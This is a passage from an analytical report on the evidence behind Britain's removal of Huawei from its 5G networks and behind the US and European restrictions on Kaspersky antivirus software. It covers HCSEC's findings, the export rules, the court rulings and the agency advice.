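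The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report already contained some of the answers. It loosely compared the total with earlier years and recorded that Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering. It also described many of the vulnerabilities as high-impact and listed common types, such as default passwords, weak encryption and memory overflows that an attacker could trigger from outside.

Jones was right about the rest. "Many" does not give a proportion, and without a breakdown by severity, outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei's products were becoming more dangerous. Without comparable reports on other vendors, they also cannot use the total to show that Huawei was worse than its competitors. The examination of the base station and the build process provides much stronger evidence against Huawei's engineering than the number of flaws does.

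Jones also wondered whether the laboratory really existed to find vulnerabilities that GCHQ could use for spying, but offered no evidence beyond the staff's high security clearance. HCSEC normally told Huawei about the flaws so that the company could fix them, which would have suited that purpose poorly. The delay in 2019 was an exception, and outsiders have only the Board's word that the reason for it was defensive.

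### Poor engineering or state interference?

The NCSC attributed the defects to a lack of basic engineering competence and security hygiene. It said in 2019 that it did not believe they were "a result of Chinese state interference", and repeated this in 2020.

The published evidence fits that explanation. The same weaknesses appeared in several product lines, and many made Huawei's own work harder. A spy seeking secret access would gain little from an OpenSSL flaw that any criminal could look up. Some of the problems were also much older than the political dispute about 5G. British officials first demanded better control of Huawei's builds in 2010.

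The NCSC's statement covers only "the defects identified", so it does not rule out a backdoor that HCSEC missed. When the NCSC first published the statement, HCSEC had confirmed a repeatable build for just one product, in a version that no British network used. For everything else, someone could have changed the program between the source code and the binary without HCSEC being able to prove it.

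The NCSC also did not publish detailed reasoning for its judgement, so outsiders cannot check whether it relied on the code alone or also on secret intelligence. The judgement is only about where the flaws came from, and the NCSC wrote that "a range of actors" could exploit them, which would include the Chinese state.

### Huawei's two-billion-dollar promise

Huawei had not always accepted HCSEC's criticism. It rejected the findings of a 2016 HCSEC report on many of the faults in its build process. Later work by HCSEC and the NCSC confirmed that the faults were real and affected products across the company.

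By September 2018 the Board was losing patience and asked Huawei for a plan to fix just one product, the 4G base station. In the document it delivered in October, Huawei acknowledged the problems, but most of the text was a general security analysis, drawn mainly from a NIST publication, and a description of how Huawei's processes were supposed to work. The Board gave Huawei another four weeks. At the next meeting the NCSC and the operators saw no substantive progress, and the NCSC wrote to the company again.

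Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming its software engineering company-wide. The HCSEC Oversight Board welcomed the money but called it "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It accepted that the programme could work in principle, but Huawei had made similar promises since 2012 without any improvement that the Board could see. The Board wanted the NCSC to confirm better quality in several versions of several products, because one good build would not be enough to change its mind.

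In 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board still had no confidence in the programme. It reported that the NCSC had seen neither a credible plan nor a reasonable breakdown of the $2 billion. Huawei's 5G products were only slightly better than its 4G ones, and HCSEC had found serious vulnerabilities in a product that had already gone through the programme. The Board acknowledged, however, that the programme was only in its second year. The Board also had no authority over Huawei's worldwide reforms and judged them mainly by the products sold in Britain.

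The HCSEC Oversight Board's last published assessment, in June 2021, was milder in tone. The Board credited Huawei with "sustained progress" on individual problems, and Huawei had fixed every vulnerability HCSEC reported in 2020. But the Board found "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected. Huawei had become better at fixing the flaws HCSEC pointed out, but its developers kept introducing new ones. The Board did not assess the $2 billion programme that year.

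The Board no longer used the words "limited assurance" in its conclusions. The NCSC now expected to give "improved technical assurance" if a new telecoms security law worked as intended. Its optimism was based mainly on the law, because HCSEC had not measured any general improvement in Huawei's software.

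## Why did Britain remove Huawei from its 5G networks?

Britain stopped operators buying Huawei's 5G equipment because American export rules, announced in May 2020, made officials doubt that they could vouch for Huawei's future products. Ministers also ordered operators to remove Huawei 5G equipment already in use, which the NCSC had not called for in its published advice. Pressure from the government's own MPs explains the removal order better than the export rules do.

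### January 2020: limits but no ban

The government began a review of the telecoms supply chain in October 2018 and announced its policy on high-risk vendors on 28 January 2020. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) sets out the NCSC's advice to operators that used such vendors, Huawei among them:

- Keep their equipment out of the network core, which checks users' identities and routes their calls.
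- Keep it away from sensitive sites and safety-critical networks.
- Limit it to 35% of the access network, the masts and lines that connect users to the core.
- Use it only under a plan for managing that vendor's risks.

Operators had three years to comply. BT said that for 5G, the cap applied to both the share of base stations and the share of traffic.

Little of the evidence behind this decision was new. HCSEC had severely criticised Huawei's engineering in 2018 and 2019, and officials had always considered the company a higher risk. The main change was that the United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. According to the NCSC, the listing did limited damage because it mostly covered products with more than 25% American content. Huawei had also stockpiled components and could replace many American chips with its own designs. HCSEC had begun examining the altered products by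 December 2019, and the NCSC expected to cope with the changes. The NCSC told the Defence Committee that cyber security alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely.

The NCSC described the 35% cap as a judgement, not a scientific calculation. It wanted each operator to use two suppliers for its masts, so that one supplier's failure would not take down a whole network. Britain had only three large suppliers: Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia. Two witnesses told the Committee that the cap was close to Huawei's existing market share. Nationally, the cap would therefore have done more to stop Huawei growing than to push it out. But BT told the UK Parliament in 2020 that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of its 4G radio network, compared with about a third of Vodafone's.

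American officials rejected the distinction between core and access network on which the policy depended. 5G can reduce delays by moving some processing from central sites to places nearer the user, and critics argued that this would make equipment at the edge of the network sensitive too. Ian Levy of the NCSC replied that operators could still group the sensitive functions and keep them separate. Senator Tom Cotton told the Committee that technical experts in the United States, Australia and Japan disagreed with the NCSC. HCSEC's findings on Huawei's code could not settle the dispute, because it was about the design of 5G networks.

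### The American export rule of May 2020

On 15 May 2020 the US Department of Commerce closed the gap that had let Huawei rely on its own chips, with a new rule that had no 25% threshold. A factory anywhere in the world now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips Huawei had designed, if controlled American technology had gone into the design software or the factory's machines. The three leading makers of chip-design software all had ties to the United States. The rule also covered designs Huawei had finished before May, so the company could not just keep ordering its existing processors.

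Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the agency immediately saw the rule as "potentially a material change in the facts". The government announced a new review on 24 May.

The rule also threatened HCSEC. As long as the laboratory was part of Huawei's UK company, Huawei would be unable to send it the affected equipment or some of the designs and binaries it needed. The NCSC said British supervision of Huawei could not work under those restrictions.

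### Why replacement chips might be impossible to assure

Moving HCSEC would not help if Huawei's new products were beyond its ability to check. The NCSC considered four ways in which Huawei might go on supplying Britain:

1. **Ignoring the American rule.** Huawei said it would not do this. The NCSC feared that the United States would retaliate with a harsher order that could stop Huawei supporting equipment already in British networks.
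2. **Buying standard processors from other companies.** Engineers normally choose a product's hardware at the start, and fitting a different processor into an old design can mean reworking much of the product. Huawei's record gave the NCSC no confidence that it could do this safely. The United States could also easily extend the rule to these chips.
3. **Making chips without American technology.** Huawei or its partners would have to recreate the design software and the factory equipment before they could make any products. The NCSC called doing this within a couple of years "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades.
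4. **Waiting for the United States to relent.** The NCSC thought this unlikely.

Even if Huawei had managed to make chips without American technology, it would have built its products in a hurry with tools that no outsider had tested. HCSEC would have had to examine the tools as well as the products, and it could not recruit fast enough to take on that much extra work. The NCSC was not sure that HCSEC could come to trust the new tools even with enough staff. It concluded that gaining confidence in the redesigned equipment would be "extremely challenging" and "may be impossible".

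The NCSC's advice was a forecast, since the equipment did not yet exist and HCSEC had nothing to test. HCSEC's reports gave the engineering half a solid basis. In the other half, the NCSC's technical experts predicted that the US government would keep tightening its rules until they had the desired effect on Huawei.

### July 2020: ministers went beyond the advice

On 14 July 2020 the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told the House of Commons that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of the year and remove it from their networks by the end of 2027. He described the American sanctions as "a significant material change" (Dowden, *2020 Statement on Huawei*, 2020). When an opposition MP asked what had changed since January, he gave the same answer (Hansard, *UK Telecommunications*, 2020).

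The ministers' decision differed from the advice that the NCSC published in summary:

| Huawei equipment | NCSC's advice | Ministers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5G equipment redesigned because of the American rule | Do not use it | No purchases after 2020 |
| 5G equipment of the older design, still in stock | Usable within the January limits | No purchases after 2020 |
| 5G equipment already in networks | Usable within the January limits | Remove by the end of 2027 |
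| Fibre equipment that connects homes and offices | Allow for a short transition, after consulting operators | Leave outside the 5G ban |

The NCSC had considered removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks and decided that the dangers of doing so "far outweighed" those of keeping the equipment. Replacing so much of the national network quickly could cause failures and would leave operators little time to defend against other attacks. That argument does not apply to removing only the 5G equipment over seven years, but the summary does not recommend that either.

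The NCSC could not rule out that a later American rule would stop Huawei from repairing its equipment, which was a technical argument for removing it. The NCSC's remedy, however, was to create a British capability to maintain the equipment. The full advice to ministers may have included more than the summary, although Dowden had promised that the summary would contain "the essence of it".

Dowden gave a more political reason in the same debate. According to the House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020), he said that MPs had sought a commitment to remove Huawei from 5G altogether, and "that is why" the government had decided to set a timetable. He promised that the law would make the removal irreversible by the next election.

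### How much did political pressure matter?

Conservative MPs had already shown that they could threaten the government over Huawei. In March 2020 a group of them backed an amendment to bar high-risk vendors from the end of 2022. The government had a majority of about 80 but defeated the amendment by only 24 votes. Ministers needed Parliament to pass a telecoms security bill, so they had to expect another attempt. Fortune (2020) reported the July decision as giving in to pressure from the United States and many Conservative MPs, although it also said the ban was largely the result of the sanctions. The Independent also cited pressure from Washington and Conservative MPs.

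American pressure was open and persistent. After the January decision, 42 members of Congress wrote to two House of Commons committees urging a reversal, and MyJoyOnline's *Huawei in the UK* reported that President Trump claimed credit for the ban in July. But persuasion had not worked in January, and Britain changed course after a US rule altered Huawei's supply chain. The resulting security problem was real, but because the American government had created it, the technical explanation for the ban is hard to separate from American influence. The NCSC read the rule as aimed at Huawei's chip production in general, so the rule is not evidence of a plan to change British policy.

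Ministers may well have welcomed the sanctions as an excuse to remove Huawei. Gordon Corera, the BBC's security correspondent, wrote when the review began that it could offer the government "a route to move away from its earlier decision". But the NCSC's advice does not read like a pretext, since officials looking for one would hardly have argued for letting Huawei go on supplying fibre equipment. The NCSC did so because an immediate ban would have left Nokia as the only established alternative. It admitted that this would expose Britain to risk and that in almost any other circumstances it would have recommended exclusion.

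The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that the government had ultimately acted for technical reasons arising from the sanctions, but thought the potential damage to Britain's alliances should have been enough for ministers to begin the removal earlier. It also described pressure to keep Huawei in the network, including covert and overt threats from the Chinese government.

The Committee's most quoted finding was "clear evidence of collusion" between Huawei and the Chinese Communist Party apparatus. City AM's *Huawei* reported that the finding was based on testimony from academics and security experts and included no new evidence. Huawei called the report "opinion rather than fact". The finding came three months after the ban, and Dowden's stated reason for changing policy was the sanctions, not collusion.

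On this evidence, Britain probably would not have banned new Huawei equipment in July 2020 without the American rule. Parliament had more influence than the rule on the order to remove working equipment. Neither decision resulted from a new discovery in Huawei's products.

### Putting the ban into law

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 made these decisions enforceable. It amended the Communications Act 2003 to let the Secretary of State designate a vendor on national security grounds and direct network operators to limit or stop using that vendor's equipment. It also allowed for new security duties on operators, whichever suppliers they used. An operator that disobeys a direction can be fined up to 10% of its revenue, or £100,000 a day, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024).

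The government used the power against Huawei in October 2022. Its *Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* turned the July policy into two bans. Operators may not use Huawei equipment in a 5G network if they bought it after 31 December 2020. They also may not use Huawei equipment in any network, except for fibre access, if Huawei changed the equipment's manufacture or supply chain because of the American rule. Operators cannot apply the second ban just by inspecting a device, because they have to know why Huawei made the change.

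The directions kept the 2027 deadline but relaxed two earlier ones for some operators. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* said that the pandemic and supply shortages had delayed the work, and that holding a small number of operators to the original dates could cause network failures. The directions moved the deadline for removing Huawei from network cores from January 2023 to 31 December 2023, and also extended the deadline for meeting the 35% cap in full-fibre networks. The NCSC agreed to both changes.

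### How far has removal got?

BT had the most Huawei equipment to replace and reportedly missed even the later deadline for removing it from its core network. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Vodafone had no Huawei equipment in its core, while Three and Virgin Media said they had finished in time.

Replacing the mast equipment was a larger job, because most early 5G depended on the 4G equipment at the same site, so an operator that changed its 5G supplier often had to replace the 4G base station too. BT's technology chief, Greg McCall, said in The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026) that by March 2026 BT had removed Huawei completely from its 5G radio network and from most of its 4G network. Ericsson now supplies BT's core, and Ericsson and Nokia share its masts equally. VodafoneThree, formed by the merger of two of the other operators, also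 chose Ericsson and Nokia for a £2 billion, eight-year expansion, according to Bloomberg's *Vodafone Picks Ericsson, Nokia for £2 Billion Network Buildout* (2025). These contracts bring Britain close to having only two suppliers for its national mobile networks, which the NCSC warned in 2020 would make them less resilient.

The official record of compliance is not public. Ofcom, the regulator, collects information from operators and reports to the government, which decides whether they have complied. In Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a member of the public asked whether the four large mobile companies had met each stage and which rules they had broken. Ofcom replied in April that it held no such list and suggested asking the responsible department. It said 35 providers had received directions, but warned that national security exceptions might apply to future requests. Outsiders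 therefore rely mainly on what the companies choose to announce.

The cost is also uncertain. Dowden told MPs in July 2020 that the January limits would cost up to £1 billion, the purchase ban up to £500 million, and the removal hundreds of millions more. He said that together they would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Ericsson, which stood to gain from the ban, reportedly called the £2 billion figure a myth.

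BT's figures suggest that the later decisions added less cost than the government feared. In January 2020 BT estimated that the 35% cap would cost it £500 million, and in July it expected to absorb the full ban within the same sum. Its security and networks chief, Howard Watson, later put the cost of the ban at £500 million in City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. The long timetable probably helped by letting BT combine some of the removal with upgrades.

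Removing Huawei's equipment may have slowed service for customers. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the work had taken longer than expected and cited a connectivity specialist who blamed it for London's weak 5G. However, the 2027 deadline applies across the country, so the removal alone does not explain why London fell behind other British cities.

### The European Union's unfinished rules

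The European Union has moved more slowly towards a binding rule. In 2020 it agreed a set of recommended measures, the 5G Security Toolbox, but left member states to decide how to treat particular suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act (Charalambous and Michael, 2026, *The spotlight on suppliers*). Under the draft, mobile operators would have 36 months to phase out equipment from high-risk suppliers.

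EU member states have since tried to soften the deadline for removing risky suppliers. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reported that governments wanted it to depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives. Operators and the Commission also disagree about the cost. *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the cost of removing Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, at up to €40 billion, about four times the Commission's figure.

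The sharpest disagreement was over whether the EU should officially name whole countries as cyber security risks. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026) reported that member states had abandoned that power by early December 2026. It could have applied to any country outside the EU, though China was the expected target. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) noted that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure.

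## On what evidence did the United States ban Kaspersky?

The United States banned Kaspersky because of what Russia could do with the company's software, without publishing evidence that Russia had done it. Officials based the 2017 order to federal agencies and the 2024 ban on sales to American customers on the wide access that any antivirus program has, Russian law and the company's ties to Russian intelligence. Neither decision relied on a published discovery of a backdoor.

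### Why antivirus software is a special case

An antivirus program reads every file and works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with more power over the computer than ordinary programs have. Its maker regularly sends it updates, including signatures that describe new threats, and the program may send suspicious files back for analysis.

Someone who controls the maker can abuse each of these functions. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised a list that the Department of Homeland Security's cyber security centre had drawn up:

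- The program could copy a document on the pretext of checking it for malware.
- An update could install malicious code.
- The maker could hold back an update that a customer needed.
- The maker could alter the program so that it ignored a particular piece of malware.

HCSEC's analysts had to consider whether Huawei's code contained a hidden way into the network, but a dishonest antivirus maker doesn't need one, because customers grant it access when they install its program. Kaspersky's competitors get the same access. In its *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018), the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that most of the features that provide this access were common to commercial antivirus software and necessary for the software to work.

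### The government's case in 2017

Politicians and intelligence officials voiced suspicions about Kaspersky months before the directive. In May 2017 six intelligence chiefs told a Senate committee that they would not be comfortable using its products. Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, issued the directive on 13 September. The directive gave almost no reasons, but Duke explained her decision in a separate memo. She later let Kaspersky see a 21-page analysis, with 47 exhibits, by Jeanette Manfra, an assistant secretary. The law allowed Duke to act against a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, so the department did not have to prove that anyone had misused the software.

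The public record contained several kinds of claim:

| Ground | Main public evidence | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The software has broad access to computers | Risk assessments by the department's cyber security centre | Technical, but largely true of all antivirus software |
| Customers' data goes to servers in Russia or accessible from it | The department's analysis of the product and its licence terms | Technical and specific to Kaspersky |
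| Russia can compel the company to help or intercept its traffic | Russian statutes and a law professor's report | Jurisdiction argument |
| Company officials have ties to Russian intelligence | Careers, official licences and press reports | Claim about people |

Only the first two grounds concern the product. The court's summary of the risk assessments describes what the software could do and mentions no experiment that caught it doing anything improper. Kaspersky commissioned a rival assessment from the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group, but the department's experts stood by their findings. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group that examined the court papers, suggested that analyzing traffic from Kaspersky's government customers could clarify the dispute. Such an analysis could have shown where the data went and whether it was encrypted, although the company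 could have changed either later.

Manfra's legal grounds were more specific. She wrote that Russian law let the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's main domestic intelligence agency, compel companies to assist it and install its equipment. The FSB also issued licences that Kaspersky needed, and could demand cooperation in return. It could intercept everything that crossed Russian networks, which Manfra said "presumably includes" traffic between Kaspersky and its American government customers. Russia might therefore obtain data even if Kaspersky refused to help.

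Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois, added that Kaspersky fell into a legal category of internet companies that had to store users' data in Russia and give the security services access to it. Kaspersky denied belonging to that category. Testing the software could not have settled the dispute, which was about the meaning of Russian law.

The claims about people concerned the company's willingness to help the Russian government. Its founder and chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, had graduated from a KGB-sponsored institute and had worked for the defence ministry. The company's top lawyer was a former KGB officer. The department cited press reports that the company had developed software with the FSB and that its technicians worked alongside the agency on investigations. These ties make secret cooperation more plausible, but a security company can also work with the police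 on ordinary cybercrime. The Internet Governance Project found no evidence in the case record that the company had cooperated with the Russian government in the way the United States feared.

In its *Complaint* (2017), Kaspersky Lab objected that the Department of Homeland Security's "principal and overwhelming" evidence was uncorroborated news reports, from sources including Fox News and the *Rachel Maddow Show*. The department replied that courts allow agencies to use news reports in national security cases and that Kaspersky had not identified any inaccurate report. It also pointed to its risk assessments and the report on Russian law. Without the news reports, the department would have lost much of its evidence about personal ties, but its arguments about access and Russian law would have stood.

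Manfra told a House committee in November 2017 that the government had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had helped anyone breach a federal system. The department's final analysis had a section headed "No Need for Evidence of Wrongdoing". Duke had read classified material, which outsiders cannot assess, but said the unclassified evidence was enough to justify the directive.

### The secret files on Kaspersky's servers

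In October 2017, a few weeks after the directive, the *Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources in reporting that hackers working for Russia had stolen classified National Security Agency (NSA) material, which an NSA contractor had put on a home computer. Kaspersky's antivirus software had alerted the hackers to files that "may have been taken from the NSA", according to a passage quoted by Davidoff (2017), a security consultant.

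Maxey reported in The Cipher Brief that Kaspersky denied any involvement in the theft. The company then published its own account. It said that in 2014 its software had detected hacking tools on a private computer in the United States and uploaded an archive containing them, as it would with other suspected malware. An analyst found source code and apparently classified documents in the archive. Kaspersky said that its chief executive had ordered the files deleted and that nobody outside the company had received them.

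The two accounts agree that the software identified sensitive American material but disagree about whether Russian hackers benefited. Examining the software could not show which account was right, because a program that uploads suspected malware behaves the same way whether or not spies are watching the server. Kaspersky's account relied on its own internal records, and the newspaper's relied on anonymous sources.

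Even in Kaspersky's innocent account, secret American files reached a Russian company through the normal operation of its product. This supports the concern about access but does not show that the company worked for Russian intelligence. The episode also does not contradict Manfra's testimony the following month, which concerned breaches of government systems, because these files were on a private computer.

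On 9 October, well before the disagreement could be resolved, the University of Michigan's *Avoid use of Kaspersky software* (2017) recommended that staff remove the company's products from their computers, citing the reports.

### Did Kaspersky get a fair hearing?

Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Department of Homeland Security on 18 July 2017 to offer information and assistance. The department thanked him on 14 August and promised to "be in touch again shortly", but he heard nothing more until it issued the directive.

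The directive gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky's products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin removing them, unless the department told them otherwise. Kaspersky filed a long response on 10 November and met officials on 29 November. On 6 December Duke upheld the directive without changes. She relied partly on the Maggs report, which was four days old and which Kaspersky had had no chance to answer.

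Kaspersky Lab called this process "illusory". Some agencies had removed the software before the department finished reviewing the company's response. In October Christopher Krebs, a senior official at the department, had publicly called the directive "a fairly strong signal" to consumers.

The government replied that the directive was the notice Kaspersky said it had not received. No agency had to remove anything until Duke had considered the company's response, and agencies that acted sooner did so by choice. Under debarment, the ordinary procedure for barring a contractor, the government can exclude a company as soon as it proposes debarment and gives it only 30 days to respond, while Kaspersky had 52. The department also said that the Maggs report only expanded on concerns Kaspersky already knew about.

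The department's answer is convincing on the legal deadlines but weaker on the practical effect, because Krebs encouraged the public to draw conclusions before Duke had made the final decision. The department also did not claim that an emergency had left it too busy to speak to Kaspersky in August.

Fourteen agencies found Kaspersky products on their systems, but the direct commercial loss was small because federal licences were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03% of the company's annual American sales. The damage to its reputation was potentially much greater. Several retailers stopped selling its products, although the electronics chain Best Buy had done so before the directive.

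### Congress and the courts

Congress soon replaced the directive with a broader ban. On 12 December 2017 President Trump signed a defence act that barred every part of the federal government from using Kaspersky's products and services, starting in October 2018. The directive had exempted national security systems and Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, but the act covered both.

Kaspersky sued over the directive in December 2017 and over the act in February 2018. It argued that the act was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws.

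The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed both cases in May 2018. It held that Kaspersky had no standing to challenge the directive, because the act would keep the company out of federal business even if the court cancelled the directive. The court therefore never decided whether the department's evidence was good enough or whether the department should have heard Kaspersky earlier.

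An appeals court upheld both dismissals that November. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) explained why the act was not a punishment. The most important test was whether the act's burden was so disproportionate to Congress's stated aim that the aim must be a cover for punishment. Kaspersky accepted that the aim of protecting federal computers was legitimate in general. The company lost only the federal government as a customer, and everyone else in the country could still buy its software.

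Kaspersky argued that Congress could have chosen a milder measure. Tatel rejected each alternative:

- A ban with an expiry date would protect government computers less well.
- Debarment would stop new contracts but leave installed software in place.
- Making Kaspersky give up its Russian operations would replace one heavy burden with another.

The company also complained that Congress had singled it out. It proposed a general law against security software from any company that did business in Russia or had servers there. Tatel answered that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky's Russian ties as different "in degree and kind" from those of other companies, because experts had warned about Kaspersky specifically. The act also ordered a wider review of how agencies removed suspect products.

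Kaspersky compared its loss of reputation to old laws that had branded people disloyal and barred them from their professions. Tatel replied that a company's reputation is a financial asset, whereas a person branded disloyal also suffers emotionally and socially. Kaspersky could also keep working in its profession, because it had many other customers.

Tatel asked whether Congress had acted reasonably on the testimony before it, and wrote that Congress did not have to wait for threats "to cause empirically provable consequences". The judges did not examine the product or estimate how likely Russia was to misuse it, so their rulings do not confirm that the software was dangerous.

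### The 2024 ban on sales to everyone

In June 2024 the Commerce Department took away private customers' freedom to keep buying Kaspersky's software, which Tatel had stressed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) barred the company from signing new agreements with American customers from 20 July. From 29 September it also barred Kaspersky from sending updates to existing customers, which made their antivirus software useless against new threats. The ban exempts purely informational services, such as training and threat intelligence, although CISA describes it as having no exceptions.

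The Commerce Department's investigation was slower than the one in 2017, and Kaspersky could respond before the final decision. The Justice Department asked for a review in August 2021. Commerce subpoenaed documents in May 2022, gave Kaspersky a proposed decision in October 2023 and received its written response in January 2024.

Commerce described three risks and rejected the company's answers to each:

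| Risk | Kaspersky's answer | Commerce's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Russia can order the company to help | Change its American operations and staffing | Employees in Russia would still have technical access |
| The software can collect sensitive data for Russia | Staff in Russia see only data that does not identify individuals | Managers can change internal rules, engineers can get round them, and some of the data could identify users |
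| The company can install malware or withhold updates | Use safeguards against malicious code | The company could still withhold updates or tell hackers which devices were vulnerable |

Kaspersky also proposed technical measures against the second and third risks. Commerce put the details in an appendix that it withheld from the public determination to protect confidential business information, so outsiders cannot judge whether Commerce dismissed a workable proposal.

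The legal argument was stronger than in 2017 because, according to Commerce, Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests. The public intelligence evidence was of the same kind as in 2017. A September 2023 assessment by CTIIC, a US intelligence centre for cyber threats, stated that Russian intelligence could access American users' data because of Russia's data laws and Kaspersky's ties to the government. As evidence of Russian hacking, Commerce cited American charges against six Russian military intelligence officers, but it did not connect Kaspersky to their attacks.

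### Could any test have cleared Kaspersky?

Kaspersky had already opened centres where outsiders could inspect its source code. The public determination does not mention such inspections, but its reasoning shows why they would not have satisfied Commerce. Kaspersky could make daily changes to the indicators that determine what its software looks for, so an inspection would soon be out of date. Engineers could also build in a vulnerability that looked like a mistake. Inspecting the code would not reveal whether an employee in Moscow had passed on a list of vulnerable computers or withheld an update from one customer.

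A test that found no backdoor could not have weakened the argument about Russian law, though finding one would have strengthened the case for a ban. Commerce also objected that none of the proposed measures against data collection was "completely effective", a standard that no method of testing software can meet.

Technical controls could still have reduced some of the risks. An independent American company could have held each update for inspection and compared it with the version that Kaspersky sent to other countries, which might have exposed an attempt to withhold signatures from Americans. Large customers could have kept more of their data inside their own networks by using Kaspersky Private Security Network, which ran the company's cloud service there, but the 2017 directive banned that product too.

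Such controls would have delayed protection against new threats, and a skilled engineer might still have hidden a flaw from the inspectors. Commerce could reasonably have decided that the remaining risk was too high, given that other companies sold antivirus software. But in the public part of its decision, Commerce does not compare that risk with the cost of a ban.

The government also did not publish an estimate of how likely Russia was to use Kaspersky in this way. The company made more than 85% of its sales outside Russia and stood to lose much of that business if customers caught it spying. That gave it a strong reason to refuse, but it may not have been able to.

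The Internet Governance Project pointed out that the argument about access could apply to any antivirus program, and that other countries could use it against American ones. Kaspersky's connection to Russia set it apart, so a better product could not have removed the main objection. The Commerce Department rejected the proposed staffing changes because they left the American business tied to the company's foreign operations. Kaspersky would have had to move control of its software out of Russia's reach to meet that objection.

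## How did European agencies and courts judge Kaspersky?

European governments largely shared American concerns about Kaspersky's access and Russian law, but they disagreed about who should stop using the software. Britain kept it off its secret systems, and the Netherlands removed it from central government. Germany advised everyone to replace it but did not ban it. None of the three published evidence that the software had done anything wrong.

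### Britain's narrow advice

On 1 December 2017 the NCSC's head, Ciaran Martin, wrote to the civil servants who run government departments. According to *UK warns government agencies not to use Kaspersky software* (2017), he told them that Russia was acting against Britain's national interest in cyberspace. He said departments should not choose a Russian antivirus company if Russian access to their information would endanger national security. Solutions Review quotes him as writing that "a Russia-based provider should never be used" for systems handling information classified SECRET or above.

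The NCSC's advice depended more on the customer than on the product. Kaspersky's program might be acceptable in a shop but not in a defence ministry, because Russia would gain far more from the ministry's files. The NCSC did not advise businesses to switch, and SupplyChainBrain reported that the agency's technical director, Ian Levy, did not consider a product's country of origin the most important security concern. For most organisations, the agency saw greater risks in outdated software and badly managed networks and passwords.

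Martin also wrote that the NCSC was talking to Kaspersky about a framework that "we and others can independently verify" (quoted in Flood, 2017). Britain was thus still open to technical checks as a source of some assurance three months after the United States had ordered its agencies to plan the software's removal.

The NCSC extended its advice after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Insurance Journal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns Organizations About Use of Russian Computer Technology* (2022) reported that the agency had no evidence that Russia intended to use Russian commercial products against Britain. The agency cautioned, however, that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". It asked operators of critical infrastructure, organisations serving Ukraine and others that Russia could target for propaganda to consider the risk. In a post reprinted by ACCA,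 an accountants' association, the NCSC said home users could keep using Kaspersky for the time being.

### The Dutch precaution and the European Parliament

The Dutch government based its restrictions on the type of institution rather than the secrecy of the information. In May 2018 it told parliament that central government would phase out Kaspersky's antivirus software, and it advised operators of vital services and defence contractors to do the same. It gave three reasons: the software's deep access to computers, Russian laws that could oblige the company to cooperate, and Russia's active hacking programme against Dutch interests. It called the decision a precaution and said it knew of no case of misuse in the Netherlands.

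The European Parliament made a much stronger claim the following month in a non-binding resolution on cyber defence. It called on the EU to ban programs "confirmed as malicious" from its institutions, and gave Kaspersky Lab as an example. Parliament did not say in the resolution who had confirmed this. In April 2019 the European Commission told a member of the Parliament that it had no evidence of potential problems with Kaspersky's products.

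The Commission's answer contradicts the Parliament's wording but not the Dutch decision, which was based on what Russia might do. The answer also does not show that the software is safe, since the Commission did not claim to have tested it.

### Why Germany issued a warning

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had earlier declined to warn against Kaspersky. It had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company or of weaknesses in its software, CyberScoop reported. On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BSI advised all users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus products, though it had not announced any new flaw in them.

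The BSI explained that safe use of antivirus software depends on trust in the maker and in its ability to act freely. It said that in wartime a Russian company might attack its customers, by choice or under compulsion. Hackers might also, without the company's knowledge, spy on it or use it to attack its customers. Because of this last risk, the company's honesty would not be enough to protect its customers.

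The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) put Kaspersky's market share at around 10%, so a hasty response could have left many computers unprotected. The BSI therefore told companies to replace the software instead of just turning it off. It pointed out that almost all well-known antivirus programs worked reliably, so most users would lose little protection by switching.

The German security consultancy Secorvo (2022) agreed that antivirus software is an ideal tool for an intelligence service. But the BSI had already warned of Russian cyberattacks in February, and Secorvo argued that no service planning such an attack would wait for weeks. This is a fair objection to the idea that an attack was imminent, but a state might also save its access for later in the war.

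### What counts as a security gap?

German law allowed the BSI to warn the public about a "security gap" in a product if there were sufficient indications that it endangered information security. The law defined a security gap as a property of a program that outsiders could exploit to enter someone's computer system, or influence how it works, against the owner's will. The BSI had not identified a mistake in the code of Kaspersky's software, such as a missing length check, which is what engineers would normally understand by the term.

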